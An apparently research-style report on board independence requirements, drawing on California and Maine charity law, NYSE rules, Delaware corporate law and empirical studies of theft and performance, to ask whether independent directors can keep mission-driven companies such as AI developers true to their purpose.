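# Board independence requirements and oversight at mission-driven companies

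## What an independence requirement says and what a board can decide

An independence requirement reserves a share of the seats on an organisation's board, usually a majority, for people who lack certain ties to the organisation. These are mostly ties of employment, pay, family and business. California imposes such a rule on charities, stock exchanges impose one on listed companies, and some companies have written their own into a charter or contract. The common rationale is that a director who depends on the chief executive for a salary is in a poor position to judge the chief executive.

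A mission-driven company is a business whose charter, owner or contracts bind it to a purpose besides profit. People often hope that an independence requirement at such a company will mean that directors without a financial stake put the mission first when that costs money, and if necessary dismiss a chief executive, halt a product release or refuse a change of structure. Whether the requirement can achieve this depends on which of a director's ties it covers and on what the board is able to do.

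### What a board does

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2015) defines corporate governance as the relationships between a company's management, board, shareholders and stakeholders, together with the structure through which the company sets objectives and monitors performance. These principles are not binding, and the rules that are come from the law of the place where a company incorporates, which for many large American companies is Delaware.

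Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, a corporation's business is managed "by or under the direction of a board of directors". At any large company, full-time officers run the business, and directors, most of whom have other jobs, meet from time to time to direct them.

The board's most drastic power is over the company's officers. Delaware law leaves their selection and terms to the bylaws or the board, and in practice the board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss him or her. Directors also approve major transactions, some of which need a stockholder vote as well. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter X. Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up* requires both for a sale of substantially all the company's assets. The board can make most other business decisions without a stockholder vote, and the state's own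 guide, Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, describes a tradition of courts deferring to directors who act loyally and carefully. The board's remaining task is oversight, which includes monitoring the risks that the business runs or creates.

Oversight depends on information, and managers control most of it. The Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records and on reports from its officers and employees. This is sensible because no outsider could check everything, but it also means a director can do the job lawfully while knowing little beyond what the chief executive's staff put in the board papers.

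### The parts of independence

"Independent" sounds like a single quality. It is better to treat it as six separate conditions:

- The director does not work for the organisation.
- The director takes no pay from it, apart from fees for serving on the board.
- The director has no close relative who works for it or takes its money.
- The director holds no equity in it.
- The director, and the director's employer, do no significant business with it.
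- The director did not get the seat from management.

Each American rule takes some of these conditions, leaves out others and sets its own thresholds, so the same person can pass one test and fail another. For example, a board member might have earned $60,000 last year as a consultant to the organisation. California's *Corporations Code section 5227* would class her as an "interested person" because she was paid for services in the previous 12 months, and it caps such people at 49 percent of a charity's board. The federal tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), uses a different threshold for the annual return that charities file. Nonprofit Accounting Basics' *Independent Voting Members of the Board* (2025) puts it at $10,000 for contractors, so she would fail that test too. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) *Listed Company Manual* sets its automatic bar at more than $120,000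 in any twelve-month period within the last three years, so her $60,000 would not trigger it.

A former employee who left two years ago and has not been paid since counts as disinterested under California's rule, which covers the previous 12 months, but not as independent under the NYSE's, which covers three years for employees. Neither rule is stricter in every case. In *Form 990 Part VI*, the IRS warns charities that its definition of independence will differ from those in state law and in their own conflict-of-interest policies, and it does not let them substitute their own. A charity can therefore correctly report one number of independent directors to the IRS and a different number elsewhere.

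The official rules are most lenient about equity, which is arguably the tie that matters most for a safety decision. The NYSE does not treat even a large shareholding as a bar to independence in itself. A director who would personally lose money if the company delayed a product can therefore still qualify as fully independent under the exchange's rules.

It is harder to write a test for whether management selected a director. The NYSE instead requires a committee made up entirely of independent directors to choose or recommend the nominees. The board must also determine that each independent director has no material relationship with the company. This can catch ties that the numerical tests miss, but the director's own colleagues make the determination. An old friend of the chief executive who is unpaid and unrelated passes every test of money and family described above.

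All six conditions require the absence of something, and none concerns what a director knows or cares about. A retired banker with no view on the mission might satisfy all six, while a safety-focused director, one chosen for or charged with limiting the dangers of a company's AI systems, might fail the first because they are an employee.

### Independent of whom

The NYSE says its concern is independence from management, which explains why it tolerates large shareholders as independent directors. Such shareholders have good reason to discipline a chief executive who wastes their money. An investor's representative may be the most independent-minded director on executive pay but the least independent-minded on whether to forgo revenue for the mission.

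Under the Delaware Code, a controlling stockholder is anyone who holds a majority of the votes for directors or has the right to choose a majority of the board. A holder of one third of the votes also qualifies if they have managerial authority and power equivalent to a majority owner's. The NYSE does not require a majority of independent directors at companies where one person, group or company has more than half of the votes for directors.

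Minority investors may want directors who are independent of a family or fund that owns the company, but when the owner is a charity with a mission, a director may need a tie to it. The NYSE's tests do not make this distinction. A venture capitalist with a large stake could pass them, but an employee whom a controlling nonprofit puts on the board to defend its purpose would fail the employment test, because the NYSE counts a parent in the same consolidated group as part of the listed company.

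Delaware courts use a related concept, the "disinterested" director, which applies to one transaction at a time. Such a director is not a party to the deal, has no material interest in it and has no material relationship with anyone who does. Nomination by an interested party does not by itself disqualify a director. Courts apply a heightened presumption that a listed company's director is disinterested if the director meets the exchange's independence criteria and is not a party to the deal. A plaintiff needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome that presumption. Meeting the criteria therefore helps protect the company's transactions from lawsuits, a legal benefit separate from how the director behaves.

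### To whom directors owe their duties

A director's fiduciary duty is a legal duty of care, which means making informed and attentive decisions, and of loyalty, which means putting the organisation's interests ahead of one's own. In an ordinary business corporation, directors owe this duty to the corporation and its stockholders. A charity has no stockholders, and its directors owe the duty to the organisation and its charitable purpose. A charity's board may lawfully choose that purpose over growth, and sometimes must do so.

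The public benefit corporation (PBC) lies between these forms. It is a for-profit company whose charter states a public benefit. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated benefit. Delaware created the form in 2013. *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, by the law firm Weil, counts nearly two dozen PBCs that are publicly traded or plan to be, and reports that the form is now common in industries that include artificial intelligence.

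The first court ruling on what the balancing duty requires came on July 29, 2026. As Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) describe the case in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, a private PBC needed capital and turned to two existing investors, one of which had two designees on the board. The board formed an independent committee to negotiate. The investors received convertible debt that would raise their holding from about 25 percent of the stock to nearly 85 percent. Other stockholders sued, complaining mainly that the committee had not tested the market properly.

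In an ordinary corporation, directors who sell control must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. The court held that PBC directors must instead balance all three interests, even in a sale of control. It then applied the statute's safe harbour, under which a director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The plaintiffs had not challenged the balancing as a whole, and the court dismissed their claims.

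The ruling, from a trial-level court, supports directors' freedom to accept less money for the sake of the public benefit. The same safe harbour would also protect informed and disinterested directors who gave the benefit little weight, provided their decision was not irrational. PBC status does very little to make a board majority put the mission first if it does not want to.

When a nonprofit controls a company, each has its own board with its own duties. The nonprofit's directors answer for its charitable purpose. The company's directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders, of which the nonprofit is only one. If the company is a public benefit corporation (PBC), they must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public benefit. OpenAI has this structure, with the nonprofit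 OpenAI Foundation controlling OpenAI Group PBC. A director who sits on both boards owes both sets of duties, which can conflict.

### One vote on a seven-seat board

Suppose a seven-seat board has four independent directors, and the other three are the chief executive and two allies. This is the smallest possible independent majority, and it would satisfy either California's cap or the NYSE's majority rule. The independent directors want to dismiss the chief executive. The motion passes 4–3 if all four vote for it, but fails 3–4 if one of them sides with management. The director who switched is still independent under every test, and the board still complies with the rule.

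Four directors on a seven-member board can fail to pass a motion the other three oppose, even if none of the four switches sides. Unless the charter or bylaws require more, a Delaware board acts by a majority of the directors present. When all seven attend, a motion needs four votes, so it fails if one of the four abstains. If one of the four is absent, the vote is 3–3 and the motion also fails. The four cannot act without a meeting, because that requires the written consent of every director. Four directors are enough for a quorum, and if only those four attend, three votes carry the motion, but it needs four votes if the other three also attend.

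A tie also defeats management's motions, so a 3–3 vote blocks a merger that the chief executive needs the board to approve. But if managers can release a product without asking the board, directors who want to stop the release need a majority. An approval right, which prevents a certain kind of decision from taking effect without the holder's consent, can therefore be worth more than an extra seat. Charters can also change the voting rules. A requirement of five votes out of seven for any change of structure would let three directors block one, and Delaware allows a charter to give some directors more votes than others.

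### Five questions for comparing boards

The number of independent seats is therefore only a starting point. This report uses five questions to compare the evidence in the cases that follow. No statute or exchange rule sets these questions out as a test.

1. **Who appoints and removes the directors?** Under the Delaware Code, holders of a majority of the shares can ordinarily remove any director without giving a reason. Four directors who dismiss a chief executive may soon lose their own seats. A charter can instead let one class of stock elect particular directors, and then only that class can remove them without cause. At the AI developer Anthropic, a body of trustees with no financial stake, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board.

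2. **What do the directors learn?** It matters whether they hear only from the chief executive or also from staff, auditors and outside testers, and whether the news reaches them before a decision or after it.

3. **What can they decide or block?** A Delaware board can give a committee nearly all of its own authority, so a few directors may be able to act for the whole. The committee cannot amend the bylaws, however, or approve a matter that the law reserves for a stockholder vote, such as a merger. And where its authority rests only on a board resolution, a later resolution can generally withdraw it.

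4. **What staff and advice do they have?** The NYSE lets a compensation committee hire its own consultants and lawyers and obliges the company to pay for them, in an amount that the committee determines. Delaware's general provisions on committees contain no such guarantee. Directors who doubt a manager's account of a technical risk need someone to check it, and a budget to pay that person.

5. **Who can enforce their rights and duties?** For PBCs the answer is narrow. Under the Delaware Code, directors owe no duty to the people whom the public benefit is supposed to help. Only stockholders who together own at least 2 percent of the shares can sue over the balancing duty, or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At a private PBC worth $10 billion, 2 percent is a $200 million stake, and investors with that much at risk may have little wish to sue for more caution.

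## Charities required to have unpaid and unrelated majorities

Shareholders can vote out the directors of a badly run business. Charities have no owners, so a manager who wants to enrich himself at a charity's expense has less to fear. According to *Constraining Managers without Owners* (Desai and Yetman, 2006), the economists Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen argued in 1983 that insiders should therefore stay off nonprofit boards. California law is less strict and lets insiders hold just under half of the seats.

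### California's cap, step by step

California's section 5227 allows no more than 49 percent of the people serving on a board to be interested persons. For boards of up to fifty people, this means a majority must not be interested persons. A board of three can have one interested person, a board of seven or eight can have three, and a board of nine can have four. A board of one or two can have none, so a founder who wants both a salary and a seat needs at least two other directors.

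The required majority is of the people serving on the board, not of its seats, so a resignation can put a compliant charity in breach. If a board of nine has four interested members and one of the other five resigns, the four make up half of the remaining eight.

Someone is an interested person if the charity has paid them for services in the past year, or if they are related to such a person. Any amount of pay counts, including a $500 lecture fee. The relationships covered are spouses, brothers, sisters, ancestors, descendants and six kinds of in-law, but not cousins, aunts, nephews or unmarried partners.

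Reasonable compensation "paid to a director as director" does not count as pay. A charity could therefore pay every board member an annual fee and still have no interested persons. The section requires only that the fee be "reasonable" and sets no dollar limit. The term "unpaid majority" is a little loose, since the rule counts only pay for other work.

Only people with standing under a separate provision, section 5142, can sue to enforce the cap. In American charity law generally, enforcement falls mostly on state attorneys general because very few other parties can bring a case. The attorneys general's charity offices have long been short of money and staff.

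If a case reaches court, the judge may make any order that is fair to the charity, including orders to elect more directors, enlarge the board or remove directors. Adding or removing one director may not be enough to meet the cap. If five of nine directors are interested, adding one outsider leaves five out of ten, which is still over the cap, so the court would have to add two. Removing one interested director leaves four out of eight, which is also over the cap.

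A breach also does not invalidate the charity's transactions. If a board with seven interested members out of nine votes to sell the charity's main asset, section 5227 gives nobody a ground for undoing the sale, although a claim for breach of fiduciary duty might. This is fair to buyers and lenders, who can hardly be expected to research the directors' relatives. But it makes the section a poor safeguard against a merger or a change of structure, because it may be too late to undo the deal by the time a court has corrected the board.

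### Who passes on a nine-seat board

A nine-member charity board that must have an unpaid and unrelated majority can include at most four interested persons. If the founder is also the paid chief executive and gives seats to herself, her finance director, her husband and her sister, she has filled all four. She and the finance director count because the charity pays them, and her husband and sister count because they are related to her.

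For the other five seats, she picks an old friend from university, the charity's largest donor, her partner in a property business, a cousin, and a retired executive who receives a reasonable fee for serving on the board. All five qualify, which gives the charity the smallest majority the law allows. She chose all five and presumably likes them.

All of this can happen without bad faith, since people who start charities recruit people they know, partly because strangers rarely want to volunteer their evenings. The five outsiders could still dismiss her without risking a salary, but as on the seven-seat board, they would all have to agree.

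Section 5227 covers only a small part of the five questions for comparing boards. It does not specify who nominates the disinterested directors or what information they receive. It reserves no decisions for them and gives them no staff or budget.

Section 5227 has a further gap when a charity owns a business. It refers to compensation by the corporation, meaning the charity itself, and does not mention salaries from a subsidiary or shares in one. Under the text, a director whose personal wealth depends on the charity's company can therefore count as disinterested, though a court might reject an obvious attempt to evade the rule. The drafters were evidently thinking of founders who put their families on the payroll, and the rule addresses that problem reasonably well.

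OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. Delaware's General Corporation Law, which covers both nonprofit and business corporations, does not limit the number of paid or related directors and allows a board of one person. Any requirement for an independent majority at OpenAI's nonprofit therefore has to come from its bylaws or from commitments to regulators, such as those it made to California's Attorney General in 2025.

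### What other lawmakers require

The Maine Legislature's *§713-A. Public benefit corporation; board* uses the same 49 percent figure. (In Maine, a public benefit corporation is a kind of nonprofit, unrelated to Delaware's for-profit form of the same name.) Maine and California define insiders differently. Maine counts a person as financially interested if they are entitled to pay for services, even if they have not yet received it. It also counts anyone entitled to a share of the net income of a firm that sells personal services to the charity, such as a partner in the charity's law firm. California's text has no equivalent to this second provision.

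Maine's list of relatives is shorter than California's. It covers only spouses, siblings, parents and children, so the founder's brother-in-law is an interested person in California but not in Maine. As in California, a breach does not invalidate the charity's transactions. The same section of Maine's law also requires a charity that gets at least a quarter of its funding from government to publish the total pay of any director or officer who receives more than $250,000 in a year.

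New Hampshire's rule mainly limits family ties on charity boards. The New Hampshire General Court's *Section 292:6-a Board of Directors of Charitable Nonprofit Corporations* requires at least five voting members who are unrelated by blood or marriage, and it bars employees from chairing the board. Its stated aims are "diversity of discussion, connection with the public, and public confidence". Churches and private foundations are exempt, and the state's director of charitable trusts can waive the rule for other charities. *Know the Law*, a guide to forming a nonprofit in the state by the law firm McLane Middleton, describes the five-member requirement as unique and more burdensome than other states' rules. The rule still allows management to dominate a board, since eight unrelated employees and one outside chair would satisfy it.

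New York's Nonprofit Revitalization Act of 2013 includes a different safeguard, which bars officers from taking part in board or committee meetings where their own pay is discussed or voted on, according to *Regulating CEO pay* (2021). The theory is that directors talk more openly when the chief executive is absent and the discussion stays confidential. The same argument could apply to discussions about dismissing the chief executive, but the provision is about pay.

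#### Credit counselling organisations

Federal tax law is stricter with credit counselling organisations, which advise people in debt and often arrange repayment plans for them. Lenders benefit from those plans and may help to fund the counsellors, so conflicts of interest can arise with clients' creditors as well as with the organisation's own insiders. Congress added the rules in 2006 as section 501(q) of the tax code (GovInfo, *Title 26—Internal Revenue Code § 501*).

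Section 501(q) sets two caps on voting power rather than on the number of directors. Employees and others who benefit financially from the organisation, other than through reasonable directors' fees, may hold at most 20 percent of the votes. This cap does not apply to creditors whose only benefit is the repayment of consumer debt. A second cap limits the combined votes of both groups to 49 percent. A nine-seat board with equal votes could include one employee and three such creditors, or four such creditors and no employees.

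People who "represent the broad interests of the public" must control the board. The statute's examples are public officials, community leaders and people with expertise in credit or financial education. This goes beyond the California approach because directors must meet a positive qualification as well as have no disqualifying ties. But the category is broad enough that most respectable candidates could probably claim to fit it.

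In an IRS example, a three-member board with two employees fails the requirement. Even one employee on that board would hold a third of the votes, which exceeds the statute's 20 percent cap. An organisation that wants to give an employee an equal vote on its board needs at least five directors.

An organisation that does not meet the conditions loses its tax exemption, and no private party has to sue first. Congress did not rely on board composition alone, and also set rules that apply however the directors vote. Section 501(q) bans interest-bearing loans to debtors and payments for referrals, and it prevents an organisation from owning more than 35 percent of the voting power of most companies that lend money or repair credit.

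#### Federally funded health centres

The most demanding mandate applies to community health centres that receive federal grants. *Chapter 20* of the Health Resources and Services Administration's compliance guidance requires a centre's board to have between nine and 25 voting members, at least 51 percent of them patients. A patient is someone who has used the centre's services within the past 24 months, or in some cases that person's guardian. As a group, the patient members must resemble the centre's patients in race, ethnicity and sex.

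Employees and their immediate families cannot be voting members, though the chief executive may be a non-voting member. The seats not held by patients go to members of the community with useful expertise, such as finance or law, and no more than half of these members may earn over 10 percent of their income from the health care industry. In HRSA's example, a nine-member board has five patients and four others, at most two of whom may earn more than that share from the industry.

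Unlike the state mandates, the rules for health centres also allow only the board itself to choose its chair or a majority of its members. An outside body with a seat can remove only its own representative. HRSA reviews the selection process, and the centre must check periodically that no board member is an employee or a close relative of one.

NACHC (2023), the centres' national association, explains that the bylaws must also give these patient-majority boards specific powers and that the minutes must show the boards using them. Each board meets monthly, sets policies, evaluates performance and approves the centre's sites, hours and services, so management cannot make these decisions alone.

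| Mandate | Limit on insiders on a nine-seat board with equal votes | Requirements for the other directors |
|---|---|---|
| California charities | At most four interested persons | None beyond lacking the listed ties |
| Maine charities | At most four financially interested persons | None beyond lacking the listed ties |
| New Hampshire charities | No cap on employees, but an employee cannot be chair | At least five members unrelated to one another |
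| Credit counselling organisations | At most one insider, and at most four insiders and creditors combined | Representatives of the public must control the board |
| Federal health centres | No employees or immediate family | At least five patients, and at most two of four non-patients with over 10 percent of income from health care |

The health centre model is the nearest of these to what a mission-driven company would need, because it selects board members with a stake in the organisation's purpose. A patient has a reason to care whether the clinic opens on Saturdays. But the stake can be small, since one appointment in two years is enough to qualify, and a patient with no background in finance may rely heavily on the chief executive to explain the accounts. The rule also allows patients who are friends of the chief executive to serve.

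The model would be harder to apply to a company whose purpose is to prevent harm to the public. A clinic can identify its patients from its records, but a company with a safety mission has no comparable list of the people it protects. Someone would have to decide who speaks for them, and that person would have much of the power the rule was meant to take from management.

### State enforcement and charities' behaviour

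Desai and Yetman's comparison of states is the best-known evidence on whether legal rules change how charities behave. They counted the laws in each state that help authorities detect misconduct at nonprofits and, separately, the laws that give authorities specific powers to prosecute it. Each law added one point to an index, whatever its strength. They then tested whether nonprofits behaved differently in states with higher scores.

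The study's first sample covered 9,324 public charities from 1987 to 2000, with 51,917 annual observations. A second sample covered 10,242 private foundations from 1994 to 2000. The study excluded churches, which do not have to file the relevant tax return, and schools and hospitals, which fall under other laws.

Charities in states with stronger detection laws spent a larger share of their money on charitable activities, were less likely to raise funds inefficiently and paid their insiders less. Foundations in those states paid out more and were less likely to delay legally required payouts. The evidence for prosecution laws was weaker. Desai and Yetman linked them to lower pay for foundation officers, but that result depended on how they set up the statistical model.

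States with strict charity laws may also differ in other ways that affect charities. Desai and Yetman therefore used an instrumental variables analysis, which relies only on the differences in laws that could be predicted from state economic conditions with no plausible direct link to the outcomes. The estimates were similar to those from their simpler analysis. Desai and Yetman acknowledge that the method has limitations here.

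Desai and Yetman found broadly similar results in both versions of their paper, though they grouped the laws differently. In the working paper (Desai and Yetman 2005), insider pay was lower where reporting requirements were stricter, and charitable spending was higher where there were stronger rules against distributing a nonprofit's money to insiders. According to the abstract of the published article (Desai and Yetman 2015), provisions for detecting and punishing misconduct are linked to higher charitable spending, larger foundation payouts and lower managerial pay.

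This is decent evidence that outside scrutiny matters, but very little evidence about boards, because the two indices measure what the state can find out and what it can do about it, not how many directors are independent. Maine's 49 percent cap also came into force only after the sample ended. Laws that expose misconduct seem to affect behaviour more reliably than laws that add to the prosecutor's powers. If anything, this suggests that information, the second of the five questions, matters more than the number of independent seats.

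### Board independence and theft

*Why Bad Things Happen to Good Organizations* (Harris, Petrovits and Yetman, 2017) studied theft at charities and measured their boards directly. It used a question that the IRS added to charities' annual returns in 2008, which requires a charity to disclose any diversion of its assets, such as embezzlement, that exceeds $250,000, 5 percent of its gross receipts or 5 percent of its total assets.

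They started with 1,177 disclosures *The Washington Post* had collected. After removing organisations that were not public charities, incomplete records and disclosures made by mistake, they had 764 diversions at 682 charities between 2008 and 2012. They matched each one with a charity that reported no diversion in the same year, worked in the same field and was closest in size. They then compared eleven governance features, including the share of voting directors who met the IRS definition of independence.

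Considered alone, greater board independence was associated with a significantly lower likelihood of a diversion. The association weakened when Harris and colleagues also accounted for whether the charity had a conflict-of-interest policy and whether its key people had family or business ties to one another. Greater independence was still associated with a lower likelihood, but the p-value was 0.118, even on a one-tailed test, which is more lenient than a two-tailed test. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real association, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

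In the full model, with all eleven features together, board independence was again not among the significant ones. Those that did stand out were:

- an outside audit, which went with a likelihood of diversion about 35 percent lower;
- management by the charity's own staff and not an outside firm, also about 35 percent lower;
- municipal bond debt and government grants, each 38 percent lower;
- a written conflict-of-interest policy, a board review of the tax return before filing, and donations with restrictions on their use.

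I would not read the 38 percent figure for grants too literally. In the raw comparison, charities with a diversion were *more* likely to have government grants, and the association reversed only after statistical controls were added. Charities with several sources of revenue suffer more diversions and also tend to have grants, so the estimate depends on separating grants from multiple revenue sources when the two mostly occur together.

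Charities with independent directors also tend to have audits and written policies, so it is hard to separate their effects with a regression. An independent board may well cause a charity to hire an auditor, in which case controlling for the audit hides part of the board's effect. The result suggests that independent directors add little protection against theft without audits and policies, but it does not establish that independence is useless.

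California and New Hampshire regulate family ties. In the full model, the absence of family and business relationships among key people was not significantly associated with diversion. It became significant when Harris and colleagues counted only the first diversion at each charity. This gives some support for limiting family ties, but the result depends on the choice of sample.

All of these figures cover only thefts that charities noticed and disclosed. A careful board might detect more theft, which would make good governance appear less effective than it is. Charities can also report having policies and committees that exist only on paper.

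The same three researchers reported in 2015 that donations rise when charities do well on seven criteria. Donors may be rewarding good governance, or well-run charities may be better at both paperwork and fundraising. Either way, the finding does not isolate the effect of independent directors.

### Independence by choice and by law

Most of the variation in studies like these comes from charities that chose how many outsiders to have on their boards. A founder who gives seven of nine board seats to outsiders probably also keeps careful financial records. Her charity may report less theft because she is honest, and it would have done so even with a board of relatives. Matching charities by size, field and year does not remove this problem, because tax returns contain no measure of honesty.

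A founder who adds outsiders only because the law requires them can choose the most agreeable people who qualify and tell them as little as possible. The benefits that researchers observe at charities with independent boards may therefore not appear at charities that have such boards only because of a mandate. On the other hand, if charities recruit outsiders after a scandal, independent boards will be more common at charities with a history of trouble, and a simple comparison will understate what independent directors contribute.

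A new law that applies to every charity in a state offers a better test, since the charities did not choose it. *Regulating CEO pay* uses New York's 2013 Act to study how the level and structure of chief executives' pay respond when executives have less influence over it. But the paper examines a change in who may be present when the board discusses pay, so it would not show what happens when a state forces a charity to replace a majority of insiders with a majority of outsiders.

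The effects of a required board majority are hard to study at health centres because the mandate covers nearly all of them. Tribal centres are exempt, and some centres that serve only homeless people, migratory farm workers or public housing residents can obtain waivers. These centres differ from ordinary clinics in so many other ways that they make a poor comparison group.

### From pay and theft to strategic decisions

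Even a perfect study of theft at charities would not show how board independence affects decisions such as whether to halt a profitable product. Every honest director opposes embezzlement, whatever they think of the charity's purpose, and stopping it deprives the organisation of nothing it should want. But honest, well-informed directors can disagree about halting a profitable product, because the organisation would lose the profit.

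The executives of a valuable company might ask the charity that controls it to give up control in exchange for a large endowment. If the charity's board agreed, the charity could then sharply increase its spending on grants, keep its executive pay modest and impress donors, all without anyone stealing anything. It would improve on all the usual measures, whether the deal was wise or betrayed its purpose.

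Desai and Yetman's analysis of asset sales is their most relevant evidence on a change of structure. They examined whether nonprofits' insiders sell assets opportunistically and found that laws aimed specifically at such sales appear to deter them. But the apparent effect again comes from a rule about the transaction, not from the composition of the board that approved it.

Indirect evidence from hospitals suggests that charities depend more heavily on their boards to remove a failing chief executive, because an outside buyer is less likely to do so. The Cato Institute's *Control Without Ownership* reports that departures of chief executives and directors rose sharply after another hospital system acquired a nonprofit hospital. But hospital systems acquired only 4.8 percent of the for-profit hospitals in the study each year, and the rate for similar nonprofits was 2.0 percentage points lower.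 The gap was especially large among hospitals that performed poorly, where a change of management would be most desirable.

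## Independence mandates at listed companies and investment funds

Most of the evidence on charities compares organisations that chose their own boards. American listed companies offer a cleaner test because Congress and the stock exchanges imposed the same independence standards on nearly all of them between 2002 and 2004. Some companies had to change their boards to comply, while others already met the standards. If independent directors affect how a company is run, the two groups should have diverged afterwards.

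Researchers have mostly measured profits, share prices, executive pay and chief executive dismissals, none of which directly measures whether a board will put a mission ahead of revenue. Dismissals are still informative, because a board that will not remove a chief executive who loses shareholders' money is unlikely to remove one who makes money but neglects the mission.

### The rules of 2002 and 2003

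The new rules followed a series of corporate failures, the best known of which was the collapse of the energy company Enron. Eleven of Enron's fourteen directors counted as independent at the time, according to Tung's *The Puzzle of Independent Directors* (2011), so the company would easily have met a requirement that most directors be independent.

In February 2002 the chairman of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked the stock exchanges to review their governance standards. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that summer. The act requires every member of a listed company's audit committee, which oversees the accounts and the outside auditor, to be an independent director. These directors may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company.

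The exchanges went further in November 2003, when the SEC approved NYSE and Nasdaq rules that require a majority of the whole board to be independent (SEC, 2003; Federal Register, 2003). The NYSE also required fully independent committees for pay and nominations, and regular meetings of the non-management directors without managers present.

Some of the independence tests are fairly generous. A director who works for one of the company's suppliers fails only if the company's yearly payments to that supplier exceed $1 million or 2 percent of the supplier's revenue, whichever is greater. An employee of a supplier with $500 million in revenue could therefore sit as an independent director while the company bought up to $10 million of goods a year from that supplier. The test does not cover charities, so the company can give any amount to a charity that a director runs, as long as it discloses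 gifts above the threshold.

The NYSE softened its proposal before approval. It cut the period for which past ties disqualify a director from five years to three, and it dropped a statement that the compensation committee has sole authority over the chief executive's pay. To help enforce the rules, each company's chief executive must certify each year that he or she knows of no violation. The exchange also gained the power to issue a public reprimand letter, a milder sanction than removing a company's shares from trading.

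Companies had to comply with most of the rules by the earlier of their first annual meeting after January 15, 2004, or October 31, 2004, according to Mondaq's *Using Categorical Standards to Determine Director Independence*. Many already had an independent majority. An early draft of *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2007) reports that roughly 76 percent of companies in its data had one in 2000, and 94 percent in 2005. Over the same period, the average share of independent directors rose from about 60 percent to 71 percent.

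The reforms changed directors' work as well as the makeup of boards. Linck, Netter and Yang, in *The Effects and Unintended Consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, studied 8,000 public companies and found that board committees met more often afterwards. Directors faced more work and more personal risk, which made people less willing to serve just as companies needed more directors. This makes it harder to credit later changes to board composition alone.

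### Why counting outsiders may predict little

Two theoretical models help explain why a company with more independent directors might not be better run, even if each of those directors is honest.

Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, treat the choice of new directors as a bargain between the chief executive and the existing board. It works roughly as follows:

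1. The board does not know how able the chief executive is, and it learns from the company's results.
2. Good results raise its estimate. The chief executive becomes harder to replace, because a successor would probably be worse.
3. When a seat falls vacant, a chief executive in this position can insist on a friendlier candidate.
4. The friendlier board monitors less closely. After bad results the bargaining power shifts back, and the board can add directors who monitor more.

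A board can lose its independence this way without anyone breaking a rule, and the bargain may be implicit. A board with a star chief executive might accept his suggestions for fear of losing him. The model implies that a board's independence is likely to be weakest after a long run of success. This is an awkward time for a mission-driven company, because fast growth may bring the mission and the business into conflict.

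The model also implies that companies add outsiders after bad years, as some charities do after a scandal. Both patterns distort simple comparisons.

In *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, Adams and Ferreira (2007) start from the board's two jobs of advising and monitoring the chief executive. The board does both better if he tells the directors what he knows. But better-informed directors can also interfere more, so he has to weigh better advice against closer control.

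Suppose, for illustration, that a board's advice is worth 3 to a chief executive, who must share information to get it. A friendly board would use the information to impose changes that reduce his payoff by 1, while a strict board would impose changes that reduce it by 5. He shares the information with the friendly board because he gains 2 on balance, but tells the strict board as little as he can. The strict board therefore has less information to act on, so shareholders can be better off with the friendly board, even though its directors are less inclined to challenge management.

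The argument depends on the chief executive's control over what the directors learn, so it is much weaker if staff, auditors or outside testers report to the board directly. It also assumes that the chief executive wants the board's advice, since one who does not has no reason to confide even in directors who are friends.

### Companies that chose and companies that were forced

In the best-known sceptical study, *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (2002), Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black measured independence at large American companies as the share of independent directors minus the share of insiders, and compared it with several measures of long-term performance. Companies with more independent boards did not go on to perform better. Companies with low profits tended to make their boards more independent afterwards, as the bargaining model would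 predict.

*Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution* (Hermalin and Weisbach, 2003), a research survey from about the same time, reached the same conclusion about performance. But it also reported that board composition is correlated with decisions about replacing the chief executive, acquisitions, executive pay and takeover defences. These decisions are closer than profits to what a mission-driven company needs from its independent directors. However, companies chose their own boards, so the correlations do not show that board composition caused the decisions.

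The new rules gave researchers a way around this problem. *When are outside directors effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) uses the rules to examine whether the value of outside directors depends on how hard it is for them to learn about the company.

Their 2007 draft includes a small model of the question. Let *C* be the cost to an outsider of becoming informed about a company, and let Δ(*C*) be the company's value when outsiders control the board minus its value when insiders do. The model assumes that Δ falls as *C* rises and reaches zero at some cost *C\**. A law that forces a switch from insider to outsider control then adds value at companies where *C* is below *C\** and reduces it where *C* is above *C\**.

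If every chief executive picked the board that was best for shareholders, companies below *C\** would already have outside control, and a mandate could only do harm. The model therefore includes a private benefit, α, that the chief executive gets from a board of insiders. He accepts outside control only if Δ(*C*) is greater than α. A mandate helps at companies where Δ(*C*) is positive but smaller than α, because the chief executive was keeping outsiders off the board for his own benefit.

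To test this, Duchin and colleagues compared companies' performance in 2000, before the rules, with that in 2005. They used whether a company fell short of the coming rules in 2000 to predict how much its share of independent directors would rise, then related only that predicted rise to its later results. This excludes the effect of companies voluntarily adding independent directors after a bad year.

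The study had no direct measure of what directors knew, so it used data on the analysts who forecast companies' earnings. It assumed that a company is hard for outsiders to understand if few analysts follow it, if they disagree, or if their forecasts are wrong, and it combined these three measures into an index.

On average, adding independent directors had no statistically significant effect on performance. Splitting the companies by the index changed the picture. Tung gives the published estimates for a 10 percent increase in the share of independent directors:

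| Measure of performance | Quarter of companies that were easiest to learn about | Quarter that were hardest to learn about |
|---|---:|---:|
| Return on assets | 1.3% higher | 1.7% lower |
| Tobin's Q (market value relative to the replacement value of assets) | 8.1% higher | 15.8% lower |
| Annual stock return | 3.8% higher | 2.4% lower |

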